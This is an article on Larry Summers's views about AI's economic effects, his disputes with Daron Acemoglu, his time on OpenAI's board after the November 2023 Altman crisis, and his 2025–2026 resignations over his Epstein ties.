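Summers gave his best-known interviews on AI while he sat on OpenAI's board, so he had some kind of stake in the industry he was discussing. At a forum in Hong Kong in March 2024, he predicted that over a generation AI could replace "almost all forms of human labor". But he did not expect a "productivity miracle in the next three to five years", according to Daniel (2024), in *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member, thinks AI could replace*. His example was self-driving cars, which had employed many thousands of people for years before any driver lost a job. The statistics count this work as labor, though it has not yet produced any output.

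So far the short-term forecast has held up. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on national productivity is still small and attributes a recent improvement mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Summers had become more hopeful by September 2025. In a published conversation with the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier, he judged the anecdotal evidence for AI to be stronger than the evidence that led Alan Greenspan to correctly predict a productivity boom in 1995.

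Summers thinks AI differs from earlier inventions mainly because it can improve itself. "Fire doesn't make more fire, electricity doesn't make more electricity," he told the podcaster Joseph Walker in October 2024. Two months later, in *The Economics of AI*, an interview with Manrai and Beam (2024), he said there was an even chance that historians would treat human-like machine intelligence as the main story of 2020 to 2040, ahead of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine.

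Walker also asked him what share of the work AI researchers did in 2024 would be done for them by AI in five years. Summers said he would be surprised by less than 25 percent or more than 75 percent, and refused to narrow the range to "about 50". In December he predicted more specifically that within a year or two AI would probably take over tasks then done by many of the people writing AI software. That has largely happened. In late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so the lower end of his range now looks too cautious. The upper end is harder to judge, because research also includes choosing what to study and deciding which results to believe.

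He was much more careful about what self-improving AI would do to the economy. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Walker asked about growth ten times as fast, which would double output about every four years. Summers thought growth could accelerate substantially but found that rate "hard to imagine", since some things, such as putting up a building, are difficult to hurry.

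He had given the deeper reason in 2013. When productivity in an industry rises fast, its products get cheaper. If people then buy only a little more of them, they spend less of their income on that industry, and it shrinks as a share of the economy. National productivity growth is an average across industries, weighted by those shares, so these industries gradually contribute less to it.

An industry whose productivity grows by 8 percent a year, roughly the rate Summers gave Walker for lighting, adds 0.8 percentage points to national growth if it makes up 10 percent of the economy. (In 2015 he had said tenfold every decade, which would be 26 percent a year.) Once the industry has shrunk to 1 percent of the economy, it adds only 0.08 points, even though its productivity is growing as fast as before. If everything else grows by 1 percent a year, national growth slows from 1.7 to about 1.1 percent.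 A growing share of the economy then consists of things that inherently take time or human company; Summers's example was twenty minutes of intimacy, which will always take twenty minutes.

This works only if people do not want much more of whatever gets cheaper. That is true of food and light but may not be true of medical research, and Summers told Brunnermeier that anyone highly confident about such demand in the long run was probably making a mistake. It also requires a large part of the economy that AI cannot speed up. If AI replaces almost all human labor, that part will be small at first, and growth could be very fast for a long time before it dominates spending. Summers never fully reconciled these two predictions.

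Stanford economist Charles Jones has made a similar argument more formally. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, because the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the rest. Jones expects these weak links to delay faster growth, possibly by decades, but not to prevent it. If AI eventually automates nearly all of them, he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia expects a shorter delay. He warns that fully automated AI research could set off explosive growth within three years, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026). Both men now work for the AI company Anthropic, though Jones finished his paper before the company approached him.

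Summers told Brunnermeier that his views on AI were "in between" those of AI researchers and most economists. He said that AI researchers, who talk of productivity growing by 10 percent a year with a quarter of the workforce unemployed, would find his views rather limited, while most economists would find them extravagant.

### The dispute with Daron Acemoglu

The economist Summers argued with most directly was Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won a Nobel prize in October 2024. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated what AI would add to productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

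- AI could do or assist with about 20 percent of the work in the US economy, measured by what employers pay for it.
- Using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of that work. He took this figure from research on computer vision.
- Where companies did use it, they would save 14.4 percent of their costs. Experiments with writing and customer service had found savings of 27 percent on labor, and labor is only part of the cost.

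The product, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, is 0.0066, or 0.66 percent more output from the same labor and capital after a decade. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and AI would probably save less on harder tasks, which have no clear measure of success to learn from.

The calculation is easy to check, and anyone who disagrees can change the inputs. Doubling all three would multiply the answer by eight, to more than 5 percent. The 23 percent figure comes from a different technology than the language models that most of the argument is about.

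Summers objected to the formula, telling Walker that Acemoglu "leaves out entirely" the possibility that AI will speed up science and improve decisions. He compared the estimate to IBM's supposed conclusion that the world would need only five mainframe computers (probably a legend) and to AT&T's failure to imagine a million cell phones.

Acemoglu had considered science but left it out because large scientific advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". According to MIT Sloan, he thinks his estimate would rise considerably if AI affected more tasks or became better at discovering new materials, drugs and services. He doubts that such gains are coming soon, and asks in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* where the new tasks for people will come from.

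Summers and Acemoglu disagree mainly about timing. Summers has so far been closer to right about whether AI can do research. Jones and Tonetti already count the prediction of protein structures among the parts of research that AI has automated, and AI has gone much further since. Acemoglu's caution about how soon research makes an economy richer is easier to defend. New drugs still need trials and new materials still need factories, and Summers himself often says that technology takes longer to arrive than people expect. The Federal Reserve staff's finding of small effects so far is compatible with either view, because most of the decade Acemoglu considers is still to come.

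### What government should do

If AI did away with most jobs, people would need another source of income. A popular proposal in the AI industry is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Summers told Brunnermeier that he was "unconvinced", because he does not believe that comfort without an occupation makes people happy. He also thinks it wasteful to treat everyone alike when government can easily identify groups, such as disabled people and 86-year-olds, who would not be discouraged from working by receiving help.

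His evidence on happiness is thin. It is mostly impressions of retired people and heirs to fortunes, and he admitted to Manrai and Beam that he had never seen a systematic study of heirs. The argument about targeting is standard economics, but it is weakest in the future he considers possible, where hardly anyone can find paid work and there is little point in protecting the incentive to look for it. Summers seemed uneasy about this. He said he was "haunted" by the thought that he might have had equally clever arguments against Social Security in 1934.

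Summers would rather expand social insurance and pay for it with higher taxes. Much of government's work is caring for the old and providing services such as health care and education, which grow more expensive relative to manufactured goods. He and the economist Natasha Sarin estimated that just keeping government working as well as it did in 1990 would take roughly another 5 percent of national output. He thought the rich should pay first, but he noted that European welfare states rely more on taxes that nearly everyone pays, and he expected the United States to follow. In 2015, when discussing inequality, he had emphasized making taxes more progressive.

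Walker asked Summers for a checklist of conditions under which government should nationalize AI. Summers did not accept the premise, saying that computing became central to national defense without nationalization and that the government put a man on the moon by closely directing the project without owning all of it. He was open to public ownership of some parts of the industry but could not say which. He also did not share Brunnermeier's worry that a few AI companies would become too powerful, because he saw quite a few competing fiercely.

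Summers said his view on whether society should plan for AI changed from day to day. Some days he worried that nothing guarantees a good outcome if everyone just reacts to events, and on others he remembered how much harm confident planners have done. On balance, he preferred "fast feedback and adaptation" to extensive planning.

That is sensible when mistakes show up early and people can reverse them, but other things he said in the same conversation make it less reassuring. He thought self-improving AI might bring a "very profound kind of discontinuity" within a decade, which could leave little time to adapt. He also feared that food delivery, streaming and AI companions would give people fewer reasons to leave home and meet, which would affect how they form families. Those effects might take a generation to become visible. Two months later he withdrew from public life, and he appears to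 have made no prominent statement about AI since.

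## The OpenAI board seat and the end of his public roles

Summers joined OpenAI's board in November 2023 as part of the settlement of a five-day crisis in which the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on investors' returns, to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit's directors controlled both. They had to serve OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, benefits all of humanity. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

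On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. By Monday, Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman, some 700 employees had threatened to quit, and Sutskever now supported him. Late on Tuesday, the parties agreed that Altman would return under a new board. Its first members were D'Angelo, Summers and, as chair, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*).

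Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the*, called Summers the "surprise addition". Metz (2025), in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*, gives the usual explanation, that OpenAI wanted his connections on Wall Street and in Washington. He also knew the technology business. He had become an adviser in 2011 to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI by the time he joined the board. He sat on the boards of the payments company Block and the training company Skillsoft, and he later advised SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company that came out of Google's parent, Alphabet.

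Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. His exhibits include text messages from November 21, 2023, in which Altman discussed possible directors with three Microsoft executives. GeekWire reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, already knew of a plan that included Summers, and that Altman told him Summers's seat was settled but others were still open.

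Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, disliked the idea of Summers joining OpenAI's board. He warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry." He called Summers smart "but so mercurial" and said the choice was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept it "given my conversations with him". Nadella then asked for Summers's phone number.

Altman had a say in choosing the people who would judge him and had talked to one of them beforehand, which was an awkward start for an independent inquiry. But the published messages do not show who first proposed Summers or what he and Altman discussed, and Smith's alarm suggests that Altman's allies did not expect Summers to do as they wished. Musk's lawyers also selected the exhibits to help their case.

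They used the messages mainly to argue that Microsoft had influenced a board it had no seat on. Nadella admitted at the trial in May 2026 that he had opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. He testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his advice. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem and that he wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

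### The review of Altman's removal

The new board's stated task was to recruit more directors and improve OpenAI's governance. It also had to establish why the old board had fired Altman. Taylor and Summers led a special committee to investigate the firing, and the committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

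On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published a summary of about 400 words. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about safety, the speed of OpenAI's work or the company's finances. It also found that the board had the right to dismiss him but had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board, including Summers, unanimously backed Altman. He rejoined the board, and three new directors were added, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested. The board also tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

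Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. This is a serious omission because WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candor, had accurately described its reasons for firing him. OpenAI therefore accepted that the accusation was the real reason, but never told the public what Altman had allegedly not been candid about. The phrase "did not mandate removal" also leaves open whether his conduct justified the firing.

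In The Economist on May 26, 2024, Toner and McCauley stood by their decision to remove Altman. They argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, citing Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they agreed AI needs effective regulation, but wrote that in six months of "nearly daily contact with the company" they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

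They also repeated WilmerHale's finding that safety had not been the reason for the firing, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). Toner herself had said, after stepping down in November 2023, that the board had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work, as Robison (2023) reported. But she and McCauley were now asking whether a company like OpenAI could be relied on to police itself, and the old board's motives for a dismissal six months earlier could not settle that question.

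Taylor and Summers also gave a weak reply to Toner's complaint that the old board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. They said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody thought to warn the directors, but it does not contradict her. The court filings support her account. McCauley testified that she found it "extremely concerning" that such a release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed it about this one. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus doubted that Taylor and Summers had written in good faith. Their article can be read more charitably as a loyal defense by directors who had already decided to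 keep Altman.

Musk's trial might have tested the review, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, excluded it after Musk objected that OpenAI was disclosing its lawyers' work selectively. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing. The defense's witnesses could not tell the jury that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation that the company relied on, because that would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting the press release that announced the results.

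### A day a week

In October 2024, Summers told Walker that his work as a director took about a day a week. He spent part of that time learning the technology by reading blogs, watching YouTube tutorials and talking to OpenAI's staff. As an economist he had once considered a statistical model with 60 coefficients large, and he was now trying to understand models with hundreds of billions of parameters. When Altman asked whether he wanted to learn to program them, he said he was too old. He aimed to understand the models in the way a person can understand physics without the mathematics.

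He spent most of the rest of his time on governance. He said OpenAI had grown in revenue and market value "probably faster than any company in history", and that the problems this brought were part of his "concern and remit". The work suited a former Treasury Secretary. But a director who comes in one day a week and is still learning the subject depends heavily on what management tells him, and cannot easily notice what a chief executive leaves out. His and Taylor's praise of Altman's openness is therefore limited evidence of it.

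Very little is known about what Summers thought OpenAI should do about safety. His main public statement on the subject as a director is the article he wrote with Taylor, which defended the company's existing measures. He was not on the safety and security committee that OpenAI formed that same week, whose members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, another of the new directors. The published record does not show whether he ever opposed releasing a model or asked for more testing, and his silence is not evidence of either caution or indifference.

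### Nonprofit or benefit corporation

By the fall of 2024, OpenAI was considering turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. When Walker asked how that would change the company's incentives, Summers replied that such a corporation can have just as much reason as a nonprofit to practice "responsible stewardship". He pointed to nonprofit hospitals, where the commercial interests of the people who work there can easily dominate. He added that the law limits how far a nonprofit can control a for-profit company, and that OpenAI needed a form that could raise capital credibly.

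OpenAI's history under its nonprofit board supports him on the first point. When Microsoft invested in 2019, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the cap on profits was larger than 90 percent of public companies and so was not "terribly constraining". Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in notes from 2022 that the goal people at the company mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's next investment depended on reaching it.

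But the hospitals show only that nonprofit status does not guarantee good behavior, not that a benefit corporation would behave as well. A benefit corporation's directors have to consider its public purpose, but they have wide freedom in weighing it against profit. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, shareholders can sue them over it but the public cannot. A nonprofit's directors have no shareholders to satisfy.

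The argument about capital is better. Sutskever said at the trial, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." But Microsoft had invested $13 billion under the old structure. OpenAI may well have needed more than investors would provide on those terms. That is a reason to change the terms, but it doesn't settle whether the public is as well protected afterward.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would give up the capped-profit arrangement, and completed the change in October 2025, a few weeks before Summers left. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept a minority stake and the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated with OpenAI and did not object.

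Musk complained in his 2024 suit that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit business without a "fiduciary duty to benefit humanity", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Under the new structure the foundation controls the company on paper, but in May 2026 seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, Courthouse News reports. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. If the foundation ever had to overrule the company, nearly all of its directors would be overruling a board they also sit on. The old structure had a similar weakness, since employees and investors reversed the nonprofit board's most important decision within five days. That history makes it more plausible that the legal form matters little, as Summers claims, but it also gives reason to doubt both forms.

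In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI. Its verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims concerned Musk's donations and OpenAI's alleged breach of a charitable trust, so the result does not settle whether a benefit corporation is as responsible as a nonprofit.

### The resignations of 2025 and 2026

Summers left OpenAI over his emails with Jeffrey Epstein, not over the company's structure or Altman. Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, had died in 2019. On November 12, 2025, a U.S. House committee released documents from his estate that included the emails. Summers had stayed in touch with Epstein for years after Epstein's 2008 conviction.

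On November 17 Summers said he was "deeply ashamed", took responsibility for his "misguided decision to continue communicating" with Epstein, and announced he would step back from public commitments. He gave up his role as a paid commentator for Bloomberg TV, and The New York Times said it would not renew his contract as an opinion writer. He was also to step down as chair of the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, and leave posts at the Center for American Progress and the Budget Lab at Yale.

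He resigned from OpenAI's board on November 19, saying that this was in line with his earlier announcement and that he was "excited about the potential of the company". Harvard began investigating his and several other scholars' ties to Epstein that month, according to Scientific American's *Economist Larry Summers resigns from posts at Harvard after ties to Epstein*, and he went on leave.

On December 2 the American Economic Association, which had given him the Clark Medal in 1993, accepted his resignation as a member and banned him for life from its events and from editing or refereeing for its journals.

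Harvard announced on February 25, 2026, that Summers would give up his professorship at the end of the academic year and remain on leave until then. He also resigned as co-director of the Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government, according to WBUR's *Harvard professor Larry Summers resigning after Epstein revelations* (2026). A spokesman connected the decisions to the university's review, which was still under way. Summers called retirement a "difficult decision". In a statement quoted in Zeale's *Former Harvard president Larry Summers to retire amid scrutiny over Epstein ties*, he said that as president emeritus and a retired professor, he looked forward "in time" to research and commentary on global economic issues.
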